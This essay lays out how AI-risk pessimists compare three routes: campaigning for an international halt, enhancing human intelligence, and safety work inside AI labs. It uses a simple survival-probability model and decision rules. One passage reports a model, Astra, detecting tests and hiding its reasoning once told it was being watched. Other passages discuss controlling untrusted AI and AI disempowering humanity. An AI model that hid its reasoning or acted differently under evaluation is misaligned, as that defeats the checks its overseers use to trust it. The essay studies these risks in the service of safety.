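# How AI alignment pessimists choose between campaigning for a halt, human intelligence enhancement and work inside AI companies

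## The three routes and the people who back them

Alignment pessimists think humanity is on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Aligning an AI system means making it reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity at large, intend. Most pessimists expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill or permanently disempower humanity. They disagree, sometimes bitterly, about what to do. Some campaign for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, some want to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment, and others work on safety inside the companies that build the most capable AI.

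### The premise and its critics

The pessimists' case starts from the fact that companies train AI systems on data and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they find out what a system is disposed to do largely by testing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, draws one of the bleakest conclusions from this. In the *Summary* of its governance research, which describes the situation as of April 2026, MIRI expects companies soon to build systems that exceed the best humans at any task, with little understanding of how those systems work and no robust means to steer them. It regards human extinction as the likely result. Even without hating humans, a system with goals that nobody intended might kill them because they could interfere or build a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

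People outside MIRI share the worry. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long been more hopeful than MIRI's founders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that there was a "pretty severe risk" even over the next six to twelve months. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment have caught up.

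Many others reject the premise. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (2026), the lawyer Preston Byrne writes of the prediction that everyone will die: "There is no evidence that this will happen." Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, though pessimists more often claim that it probably will. Many other people expect something less drastic. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes their view in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) as the belief that AI will for now be a revolution on the scale of industrialisation or the internet, without replacing everything that humans do. For people who believe this, the pressing question is who gets to share in the technology, and they have little reason to choose between the three routes.

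Byrne is right that nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, so the pessimists can offer only indirect evidence. Luisa Rodriguez recounts the safety tests on OpenAI's model Astra in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, an episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The model detected that it was being tested around half the time, and when testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. Findings like these undermine the methods a company would use to check that a system is safe, but the claim that a more capable system would turn on its makers still rests on argument.

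### What success would look like

A halt is an internationally enforced stop or long slowdown in progress toward superintelligence. MIRI says a stable halt must cover every dangerous kind of AI activity, last, apply everywhere, and be enforceable. Governments would track and restrict the advanced chips that AI training needs. They would also limit the publication of algorithmic improvements, since a good enough algorithm would let someone build superintelligence with far fewer chips, and they would steer key researchers toward safer work. If the political will for this is missing, MIRI would settle first for an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments stop AI development later if they chose to. It argues that even people who see no need for a halt could support having the option, and that building the machinery could take years.

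MIRI reached this position by elimination. It rejected a US national project to win the race because the US would be racing to build systems it could not steer, and even if it won, the AI would hold the power. It rejected the present light-touch regime for doing nothing about loss of control. It also considered a standoff in which states sabotage each other's projects, or threaten to, but found that states would have to spot a dangerous project in time and that the standoff could end in war.

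Most versions of a halt would leave existing chatbots running. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a supporter explaining that the US and China would both slow the training of new models but keep running the ones they have. The supporter wants agreed red lines that would trigger the pause and green lines for winding it down. Backers of a halt generally do not want to give up superintelligence forever, and MIRI's leaders have said they would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built it. A halt therefore succeeds only if it lasts long enough for something else to go right.

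Human intelligence enhancement means using biological or other methods to produce people much more intelligent than today's, in the hope that they could solve alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of cognitive ability. MIRI (2024) records a proposal from Soares that researchers stop trying to build general AI from scratch and instead pursue cognitive enhancement or whole-brain emulation, running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. Part of the appeal is that a regulator would struggle to tell when it had become safe to push AI further, whereas enhancement has far lower risks and much clearer criteria for success.

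People who discuss human intelligence enhancement do not always have the same outcome in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project. In the comments under one of the group's announcements, a reader asked why it had left enhancement out of its scenario for a long shutdown of AI. Kokotajlo had pictured a tiny population of exceptionally gifted children, while the reader meant a whole population whose average IQ had risen by three standard deviations, or 45 points. The reader suggested that such people might also find ways to delay superintelligence for longer. Kokotajlo thought that version very unlikely even within sixty years. The small-group version would require much less of society, but its success would depend on what a few people chose to work on and whether anyone listened to them.

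Inside-lab work is safety research, advocacy or decision-making by concerned people employed at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is the only one of the three routes that could in principle succeed without a halt. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi sketches how a company could combine ordinary stopgap techniques for long enough that its AI can take over the alignment research, after which the AI's own alignment would, with luck, reinforce itself. He thinks this might be possible but sees many places where it could fail. Under this plan, the staff never have proof that the system is safe and need only build an AI they can trust with the next piece of the work.

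Staff can also change what their employer does. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to resign in public. He thinks companies listen partly because many of their staff want to do the right thing, and partly because they fear losing the talent they need. So someone who takes the inside-lab route can end up resigning as a form of campaigning.

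### How MIRI came to campaign

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins for a purpose outside these three routes, which was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. This goal assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. He came to believe this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what it then called the Friendly AI problem. It spent some years building a community of people interested in existential risk, began working on the mathematical theory of agents in 2013, and started a set of more engineering-heavy projects in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

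After two years of searching for a new direction, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research in 2023. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why in the strategy update of January 2024. MIRI's policy objective was to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood such systems far better and could keep malicious or careless people from getting them. Until recently, MIRI had placed more hope in a technical solution, although the field had made little progress, because the difficulties of reaching such an agreement seemed so obvious.

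Two things changed that. MIRI became even less hopeful about a timely technical solution, in part because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. In a poll that autumn, its researchers' median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence. MIRI also became more hopeful about persuasion. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, spoke publicly about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking the participants for their probability of doom.

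None of this made MIRI optimistic. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan the institute knew of seemed even less likely to. The signs he lists show attention to the issue, but a treaty is still a long way off. MIRI acknowledged that opinion would have to shift further before governments changed course. It also thought policymakers could build on the groundwork later if a serious but survivable AI disaster frightened them.

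Some of MIRI's own staff disagreed, including Lisa Thiergart, whose dissent appeared in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and she expected more from influencing decision-makers at the AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A commenter on the update objected to the pessimism itself. By their count, only ten or twenty people had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure is weak evidence about whether the problem is soluble. For comparison, physicists looked for the ether for decades before special relativity arrived quite suddenly. The objection is a fair warning against inferring too much from a short and narrow record, but it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough before superintelligence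 arrives.

Another commenter worried that if MIRI told the public that alignment was very hard and the field then made progress, or seemed to, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed for any other message. MIRI's side replied that it should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

### The other main actors

ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, lobbies legislators for a halt. PauseAI organises volunteers and street protests in several countries. Its British branch called a March Against AI Extinction in London for 21 November 2026, which Shapira (2026) advertised to his podcast audience in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*

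The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, its first scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and reached millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance. The group differs from MIRI on what it thinks is achievable. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

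Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, studies how a company could get useful and safe work out of an AI system that it does not trust. Its best-known members are Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt. The subtitle of Shlegeris's essay *Ten people on the inside*, "A scary scenario that's worth planning for", conveys the spirit of much of the group's work fairly well.

The most visible promoters of enhancement are a small group in the same city around the Berkeley Genomics Project, which advocates reproductive genetic technology. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, helped found the project.

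Safety staff at the AI companies have no single organisation, but more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. Their employers have their own rationale for staying in the race. That September, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said, "You can't do safety from second place".

### The lettered plans

Much of the argument among these people uses letters as shorthand for plans, though their meanings vary by author. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, introduced a scale that runs from the most political will to the least. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and gives about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years over its nearest competitor. Plan C relies on the leading company alone, which uses a lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, the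 company mostly does not care about the risk, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody is making an effort, and the sensible thing is to work on political will. Greenblatt concluded that people should put most of their effort into C and D, even though A carries the least risk.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which had Greenblatt as one of its six named authors, reused most of the letters. It calls its Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the plan, the US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. They then gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems on a par with the top human geniuses, keep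 those systems inside secure facilities, and set them to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040.

Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but is not a listed author, gives several reasons not to wait longer. Arms-control deals tend to collapse, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The planners expect to miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and they calculate that a cheating government could turn a hidden stock of that size into a decisive advantage after a little over a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous system on ordinary academic hardware. Humanity would also continue to face other risks during the wait, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

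Plan S, for people who are not persuaded by these reasons, would stop development outright, for decades if necessary. One of the scenario's authors called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". A contributor from Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, prefers either Plan S or a variant he calls "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of computing power and let research on algorithms continue at the slower pace that results. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog has suggested ControlAI's proposal, *A Narrow Path*, as another example from the Plan S end of the range.

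Of the scenario's remaining plans, Plan B is to fight China. Plan C is to "burn the lead", meaning the leading company uses its months of advantage to work on safety. Plan D is simply to race.

Then in late 2026 Alexander reduced the scheme to two plans. As Zvi reads him, Plan A now covers any plan that works toward a global pause, including Plan S, and Plan C covers everything else. Alexander made the change in an essay against what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the view that companies, employees and countries who take the danger seriously should stop at once, whatever their rivals do.

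| Label | Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Alexander, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation, about ten years for safety work | Verified US–China deal, superintelligence in 2040 | Any global pause |
| B | US government secures a lead of one to three years | The US fights China's AI effort | Part of Plan C |
| C | Leading company uses a lead of two to nine months | Leading company burns its lead on safety | Every plan without a global pause |
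| D | Small internal team with limited computing power | Race to superintelligence | Part of Plan C |
| E | Almost no safety effort, so build political will | Not used | Not used |
| S | Not used | Stop development outright, for decades if need be | Part of Plan A |

The wider usage can mislead, because someone who "supports Plan A" in Alexander's sense may want managed progress to superintelligence by 2040 or may want nobody to build it for fifty years. His Plan C likewise groups a company that uses its whole lead for safety work with one that uses none of it. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's own order of preference, which starts with a mutual pause that includes governments. Next is a pause that the most safety-minded companies negotiate among themselves, which would presumably have to count as Plan C on the two-way scheme.

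## Decision rules when every route will probably fail

Alexander's split between futures with a global pause and futures without one lends itself to a simple calculation. Let q be the probability of a halt, h the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and n the chance that it survives if there isn't. The overall chance of survival, P, is then

P = q·h + (1 − q)·n

Each of the three routes mainly affects one of these variables. Campaigners try to raise q. Safety staff at the AI companies try to raise n, since their work matters most if the race continues. People working on human intelligence enhancement try to raise h, assuming that enhancement will arrive too late unless a halt allows time for it.

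### What one more point is worth

We can compare the routes by how much P rises when q, n or h goes up by one percentage point and the other two stay fixed. An extra point of q moves one point of probability from futures without a halt, where the chance of survival is n, to futures with a halt, where it is h, so P rises by h − n points. An extra point of n helps only if there is no halt, so it raises P by 1 − q points, while an extra point of h helps only if there is a halt, so it raises P by q points.

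If a halt has a 5% chance of happening (q), and the chance of survival is 60% with a halt (h) and 10% without one (n), the overall chance of survival is 12.5%, with 3 points coming from futures with a halt and 9.5 from futures without. These round numbers are for illustration and are nobody's considered estimates. With them, a one-point increase in q raises the overall chance of survival by 0.5 points, compared with 0.95 for n and 0.05 for h.

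On these figures, inside-lab work looks like the best option and enhancement looks close to hopeless. The advantage of n over q is fairly robust when a halt is unlikely, because adding a point to n helps more than adding a point to q whenever q + h − n is less than 1. Even someone who was sure that a halt would save everyone (h = 100%) would gain slightly more from a point of n, 0.95 against 0.9.

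Suppose a gloomier pessimist puts n at only 1%. P drops to 3.95%, and the share of it that comes from futures with a halt rises from about a quarter to about three-quarters. But the value of an added point hardly changes. A point of q is now worth 0.59, and a point of either of the other two is worth the same as before. So these marginal values alone can't take anyone from "we will almost certainly die without a halt" to "we should campaign for a halt". That step also requires a claim about how hard it is to gain a point of each.

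### What a point costs

A donor who wants the most survival per dollar divides the survival gained from a percentage point of q, n or h by the cost of that point. With n at 10%, campaigning beats inside-lab work if a point of q costs less than about 53% as much as a point of n. With n at 1%, the threshold rises to about 62%. Enhancement is the best choice at n = 10% only if a point of h costs less than a tenth as much as a point of q and less than a nineteenth as much as a point of n.

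That may still be possible, because some points are much easier to get than others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a grant could buy 0.02 points of q, 0.01 points of n or 0.3 points of h. The chance of survival would then rise by 0.01, 0.0095 or 0.015 points respectively, so enhancement would come first. A halt with no plan for using the time might leave a lot of room for improvement, while a few more lobbyists might barely change the odds of a treaty. The ranking depends on these guesses, and a modest change in any of them can reverse it.

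One natural guess is that effort raises a probability by a fixed proportion, so work that would lift a 10% chance to 11% would lift a 1% chance only to 1.1%. The table compares this assumption with the simple one-point calculation. Gains are in percentage points of survival probability.

| Route | Value of one added point | One point, n = 10% | One point, n = 1% | Figure rises by a tenth, n = 10% | Figure rises by a tenth, n = 1% |
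|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt advocacy (raises q) | h − n | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.295 |
| Inside-lab work (raises n) | 1 − q | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Enhancement (raises h) | q | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If improvements are proportional, work inside AI companies falls from first place to last as n drops from 10% to 1%. Enhancement looks far better than it did, because a tenth of 60% is six percentage points.

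This bears on Alexander's argument for protecting the no-halt plans. As Zvi summarises it, a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, and a large portion of humanity's victories come from futures where it doesn't. With n at 10% that is correct, since those futures supply 76% of the survival chance. But a donor needs to know where more effort would add most, and the share of victories is a reliable guide to that only if the same effort would increase each route's contribution by the same percentage. The share would overstate the value of funding no-halt plans if those futures contain an obstacle that money can't remove. It could also understate that value if almost nobody has worked on raising n and the first few improvements are cheap.

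The routes also change each other's value. Success in campaigning makes enhancement more worthwhile and work inside labs less so. If q rose from 5% to 30%, each point added to h would raise the chance of survival by 0.3 points instead of 0.05, and each point added to n would raise it by 0.7 instead of 0.95. If q started at 5% and campaigners added ten points to it, survival would rise by 5 points. If enhancement researchers instead added ten points to h, it would rise by 0.5. Both gains together would raise it by 6.5. A community that expects its campaign to succeed therefore has a reason to start on enhancement before the campaign succeeds.

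### What the formula leaves out

The formula's inputs are people's opinions. Nobody has observed how much money it takes to raise the chance of a treaty by one percentage point, and nobody can rerun history with a different budget to find out. A result such as 0.0095 therefore looks far more exact than the guesses behind it. The formula is mainly useful for locating disagreements. If two people agree on q, h and n but back different routes, they must disagree about costs or about something outside the formula.

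This model leaves out a lot. A halt could last two years or fifty, and could cover most of the world's chips or nearly all of them, so a single h averages over very different situations. An action meant to change one variable can also change another, as when a campaign draws safety staff out of the companies. Some work also helps whether or not there is a halt. A safety technique that added a percentage point to both h and n would raise the overall chance of survival by a full point, since q and 1 − q add up to one.

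The formula also gives every kind of survival the same score. The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) in effect objects to this in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, claiming that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. They argue that AI progress depends entirely on rising investment and steadily improving computer chips. In their view, investment depends on momentum and investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter from which the field would struggle to restart.

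The model can account for this objection by letting w be the value of surviving through a halt, relative to surviving the race with an aligned superintelligence. A point of q is then worth w·h − n. With h = 60%, a halt stops being worth anything when w falls to one-sixth if n = 10%, or one-sixtieth if n = 1%. The objection therefore has some force against people who think the race is a reasonable gamble, but very little against a deep pessimist. wolajacy also weakens the objection by accepting that chips would keep improving in the long run if civilisation in general keeps progressing. In that case, an AI winter would mean a long delay rather than a permanent loss.

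### Death with dignity

People who believe that P is 4%, or far less, may stop trying. In April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed that they aim to help humanity "die with dignity". He defined dignity as an improvement in the log-odds of survival, as Ladish points out in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, so he wasn't recommending resignation.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from a 1% chance of survival to 2% adds about one bit, and so does going from 0.001% to 0.002%. Going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.06 bits, so an increase of one percentage point adds about eighteen times as many bits from a 1% starting point as from 50%.

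Yudkowsky wanted the change to log-odds partly for its effect on morale. He had written that doubling humanity's chances would "only take them from 0% to 0%", which makes a real achievement sound discouraging. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three ways to avoid this discouragement. People could change their psychology so that long odds stopped discouraging them, but few manage it. They could persuade themselves that something they do will make survival likely. Or they could change the goal from humanity surviving the century to their own actions improving the log-odds that it does, which would let them make progress by degrees instead of only succeeding or failing.

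Applying the new scale to the overall chance of survival doesn't change what anyone should do. Log-odds rise whenever probability rises, so the action that leaves P highest also leaves the log-odds highest. In the example with n = 10%, one more point of q, n or h adds 0.065, 0.121 or 0.007 bits respectively, which ranks them in the same order as before.

The two scales can rank projects differently when somebody scores several scenarios separately and then averages the scores. Suppose a donor gives equal weight to two views of alignment. If it is moderately hard, humanity has a 50% chance of survival, and if it is extremely hard, 0.1%. One project would raise the 50% to 60%, and another would raise the 0.1% to 1%. The first adds 5 percentage points to the overall chance of survival and the second adds 0.45. But the average gain in log-odds is about 0.3 bits for the first and 1.7 bits for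 the second, so a donor who averaged the bits would choose the second project, even though it adds less than a tenth as much to the overall chance of survival.

Averaging log-odds also makes people too cautious about gambles. Suppose a bold campaign has an even chance of raising P to 20% or cutting it to 1%, while a quieter one would leave it at 10%. The bold campaign gives a 10.5% chance of survival overall, so it is slightly better. But averaging log-odds favours the quiet one by more than one bit, because the fall to 1% lowers the average so much. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this mistake because it applies to humanity's overall odds, but a pessimist who uses "dignity" loosely could easily make it, especially by giving extra weight to the bleakest scenario because progress there feels more heroic.

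### Playing to one's outs

Ladish agrees with the goal of raising the log-odds but dislikes the name "dying with dignity". Searching for the phrase turns up terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, an image he finds peaceful but unlike someone fighting to survive. He prefers "playing to your outs", an idea from a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix about the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly is tempted to limit the damage and take small gains, which almost always ends in defeat. A good player works out what luck could still win the game, whether drawing a certain card or the opponent failing to draw one, and plays as though it will happen.

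Ladish says the strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. Still, the card game takes into account whether effort can change the result, which the marginal values leave out. If no feasible amount of safety research could move n off zero, a point of n would be worth 0.95 but nobody could gain one. The player has to look for routes where effort can make a difference, even if success is unlikely on all of them.

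The danger is that people will choose an appealing but unlikely plan and then act as though it had already succeeded. Yudkowsky warns that they seldom stop at one such assumption. He says that each time they meet another fact that would doom the plan, they assume it away on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise. A plan that would work half the time if four assumptions held, each with an independent one-in-five chance, has a 0.08% chance of working. Its supporters may still believe the chance is 50%, and the plan may take money from work that would have helped in the world as it is.

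Ladish accepts that his framing carries this risk, but he distinguishes a comfortable assumption from a condition that must hold in any future where humanity survives. He expects any workable plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it legitimate to start on one while doubting that the others will happen in time. Unlike in *Magic*, nobody knows what is in the deck, so playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them. He mentions searching for alignment strategies, exceptionally talented researchers, and kinds of AI governance that would buy time.

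Someone working on enhancement when q is 5% is in that position. They need not believe that a halt is coming, but they do have to value their work at a twentieth of what it would be worth if a halt were certain, and compare that with what they could do to raise q or n. Their reasoning becomes a stacked assumption if they leave out the factor of q because the work would be pointless without a halt.

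### Breadth-first plans

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* also criticizes long chains of conditions. In a depth-first plan, each step relies on its own condition, and the plan fails if any condition fails. A breadth-first plan contains several actions that rely on different conditions, so one can work when the others don't.

The main example is Google's safety plan of April 2025, which the essay rates as the best from any frontier company. The essay still lists eight conditions that must hold for the plan to work, and says there are more. AI capabilities must advance without large jumps, and there must be time to work out protections after a stronger capability appears. Somebody must know which level of capability is dangerous, and the tests must detect it. Google must be able to trust the AI it uses for alignment research, catch it misbehaving, or do without trusting it. The company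 must also devote enough computing power to alignment instead of something more profitable. An AI good enough to solve alignment must not itself be an existential threat to humanity, and a system short of superintelligence must be able to solve the problem. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be 43%. At 80% each, it would be 17%.

Independent alternatives have the opposite effect. Three routes that each have a 10% chance of working give a 27% chance that at least one works. The combined chance is lower if the routes share a requirement. Suppose all three need governments to take the danger seriously, that the chance of this is 20%, and that each route then has an independent 50% chance of working. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 17.5%. A planner who ignores shared requirements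 will overestimate the chance that at least one route works.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* also uses breadth to argue for a halt. It describes a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which considers four possible futures and what success would require in each, as the broadest plan published. Barnett and Scher favour building an off switch and then halting. The essay interprets their report as implying that this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways to succeed, though it notes that they don't quite put it that way. The number of conditions is weak evidence because it depends on how finely one divides the plan. "Governments agree and keep to it" could be one condition or a dozen. A footnote in the essay acknowledges that the joint probability of all the conditions matters, not how many there are.

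A commenter on the essay suggested another sort of breadth, combining many cheap measures that are each unlikely to work but don't interfere with one another. Their example was writing stories in which AI systems behave well, in the hope that developers would include them in training data and later systems would pick up the behaviour. One person had received a grant for $5,000 worth of AI-generated science fiction of this kind. A large part of the appeal of such stories is that nobody would object to them, which few people would say of all three main routes.

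A donor who trusts the numbers should fund whichever route gives the most per dollar until it stops doing so. Spreading money across routes has no value in itself, because the formula already adds up survival across futures with and without a halt. It makes sense when each route has diminishing returns, which is likely for small organisations that can only hire so fast. It also makes sense as a precaution for donors who suspect they have left something important out of their list of conditions.

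### Refusing to take part

Every rule so far would allow someone to help build superintelligence if doing so raised the chance of survival. Many pessimists think helping to build it is wrong whatever the odds. A moral constraint like this rules out some actions before a person chooses the best of the rest, whereas a drawback would only be weighed against an action's benefits. Someone who holds this constraint would turn down a job at a frontier company even if a point of n were worth 0.95 and had almost no downside.

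How much the constraint rules out depends on how people state it. Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, employees should quit whether they work on capabilities or alignment, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. A narrower version would forbid building more powerful systems but allow safety research. Both versions permit campaigning and enhancement, so neither helps anyone choose between them.

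Zvi says he is not a deontologist, but he calls racing to superintelligence under present conditions "rather deontologically evil". He rejects the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. But he accepts that a person might decide to do it after weighing the harms and benefits, as long as they don't pretend it is something else. On this view, the wrongness counts heavily against racing, but a large enough increase in the chance of survival could outweigh it.

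Vitalik applies a rule he learned from Alexander's own earlier essays, which is to treat people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander used to distinguish symmetric weapons, such as violence, which serve good and bad people equally well, from asymmetric ones, such as honest debate, which favour whoever is right. To Vitalik, racing ahead to make AI safe looks like a symmetric weapon, because any company can tell itself that it is the responsible one. He compares Alexander's careful version of the plan with an American entrepreneur's openly jingoistic one and finds that both lead to the same behaviour in practice, with each side speeding up because it believes it is the good side.

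Alexander replies, in a passage Pace quotes at length, that he too wants a bargain that benefits everyone, but that the better side should not simply surrender when bargaining fails. He votes for Democrats as the lesser of two evils. He would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it so that bad people don't dominate the conversation.

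Pace answers with three analogies of his own. In the first, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a second militia arms to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second militia or arrest its members too. In the second, people are dying from addiction to a social network, and a rival group builds an equally lethal one, planning to make it safer once everybody has joined. In the third, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitors' staff.

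The two sets of cases differ in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory would not destroy Ukraine, but Pace's second social network goes on killing its users. A good part of this moral argument therefore depends on the factual question of how likely the more careful company's own system is to kill everyone. Alexander's analogies fail if that is very likely, because the careful company is then hardly a lesser evil, while Pace's cases lose much of their force if it is fairly unlikely. The Mexican example also makes the objector's case look stronger than it is, because the government there has the power to arrest both sides, whereas an employee who resigns from an AI company can't stop the other companies.

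Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the odds. A person who thinks it wrong to impose a risk of death on billions of people without their consent will still object to imposing a 5% risk, even if a rival would otherwise impose 10%. The formula doesn't capture this objection because it has no term for who causes the deaths.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

If human survival means trillions of future lives, then multiplying probabilities by stakes makes a one-in-a-billion chance of securing it outweigh almost anything else a person could do. People who decide this way would end up following whoever claims the largest stakes. This problem is usually called Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

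All three routes aim at the same outcome, so its value cancels out when a donor compares them. A survival chance of 12.5%, or even 4%, is not tiny, though one person's contribution to it may be. The case for contributing doesn't depend on future generations, because even a one-in-ten-million increase in the chance that the eight billion people now alive survive does as much good, on average, as saving 800 lives. Voters and blood donors accept similar reasoning about small contributions to large results.

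The worry is more serious for schemes whose supporters can't explain how they would work. If nobody can tell whether a scheme adds a millionth to the chance of survival or takes a millionth away, multiplying by a vast stake only magnifies the error. Desperate and violent plans are the clearest case. Ladish says most of them are unlikely to work, and that long odds don't justify carrying out bad plans. Yudkowsky adds that low odds weaken the usual excuse for breaking ethical rules. A person might be tempted to lie or do harm if it would save the world, but a pessimist expects the plan to fail anyway, and so would be doing harm for very little chance of saving the world.

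## Breaking down the probability that an international halt succeeds

q is the probability that several events all happen. The US government has to want a halt, and China has to agree to it. They have to finalize an agreement before anyone builds superintelligence, and each needs a way to check that the other is complying. The agreement then has to last long enough, and people have to use the time well.

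The figures in this table are invented. Each probability assumes that everything above it has happened, so the 60% for China is the chance that China agrees to a halt if Washington already wants one.

| Condition | Chance, given everything above it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The US government wants a halt | 40% | 40% |
| China agrees | 60% | 24% |
| They conclude a text in time | 50% | 12% |
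| Each side can check compliance | 70% | 8.4% |
| The deal holds long enough | 60% | 5.0% |
| People use the time well | 60% | 3.0% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 5%, the value of q in the earlier example, and the sixth is h. Although four of the six conditions are more likely than not, the halt has only a 3% chance of succeeding. Humanity's overall chance of a good outcome is higher, because some futures without a halt also turn out well.

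### Why long chains give low answers

A well-known example of this method estimates the danger itself. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the question of how likely AI is to disempower humanity permanently by 2070 into six premises. He gave a 65% chance that it would become feasible to build systems that plan, understand their strategic position and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. He put the chance of strong incentives to build such systems, if they were feasible, at 80%. He then gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still looked attractive to deploy.

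His fourth premise, to which he gave a 65% chance, was that some of the deployed systems would seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. He gave a 40% chance that this would grow until nearly all of humanity had lost power, and a 95% chance that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of what humanity's future could be worth. Multiplying the probabilities of all his premises, including the first three, gives about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

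Critics think long chains like this make estimates too low, an error Yudkowsky calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith describes three ways it can happen, and all of them apply to a halt. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they give the later steps roughly the probabilities those steps have today. They also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the result. Someone who splits China's consent into three parts and gives each 80% ends up with 51% instead of 60%, without having learned anything new about China. Finally, the outcome can happen even if one of the steps doesn't, because there may be another way to reach it.

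Carlsmith accepts that last point and treats his figure as a lower bound. He also tried versions with fewer premises and versions framed around how things might go well. But he adds that a short argument can rest on many unstated assumptions, and that some outcomes do need many things to go right. The same biases that lowered his estimate of catastrophe also lower an estimate of a halt's success when it is calculated by multiplying a chain of probabilities. A pessimist who rejects his 5% because he multiplied too many cautious numbers should be just as suspicious of a 3% chance for a halt.

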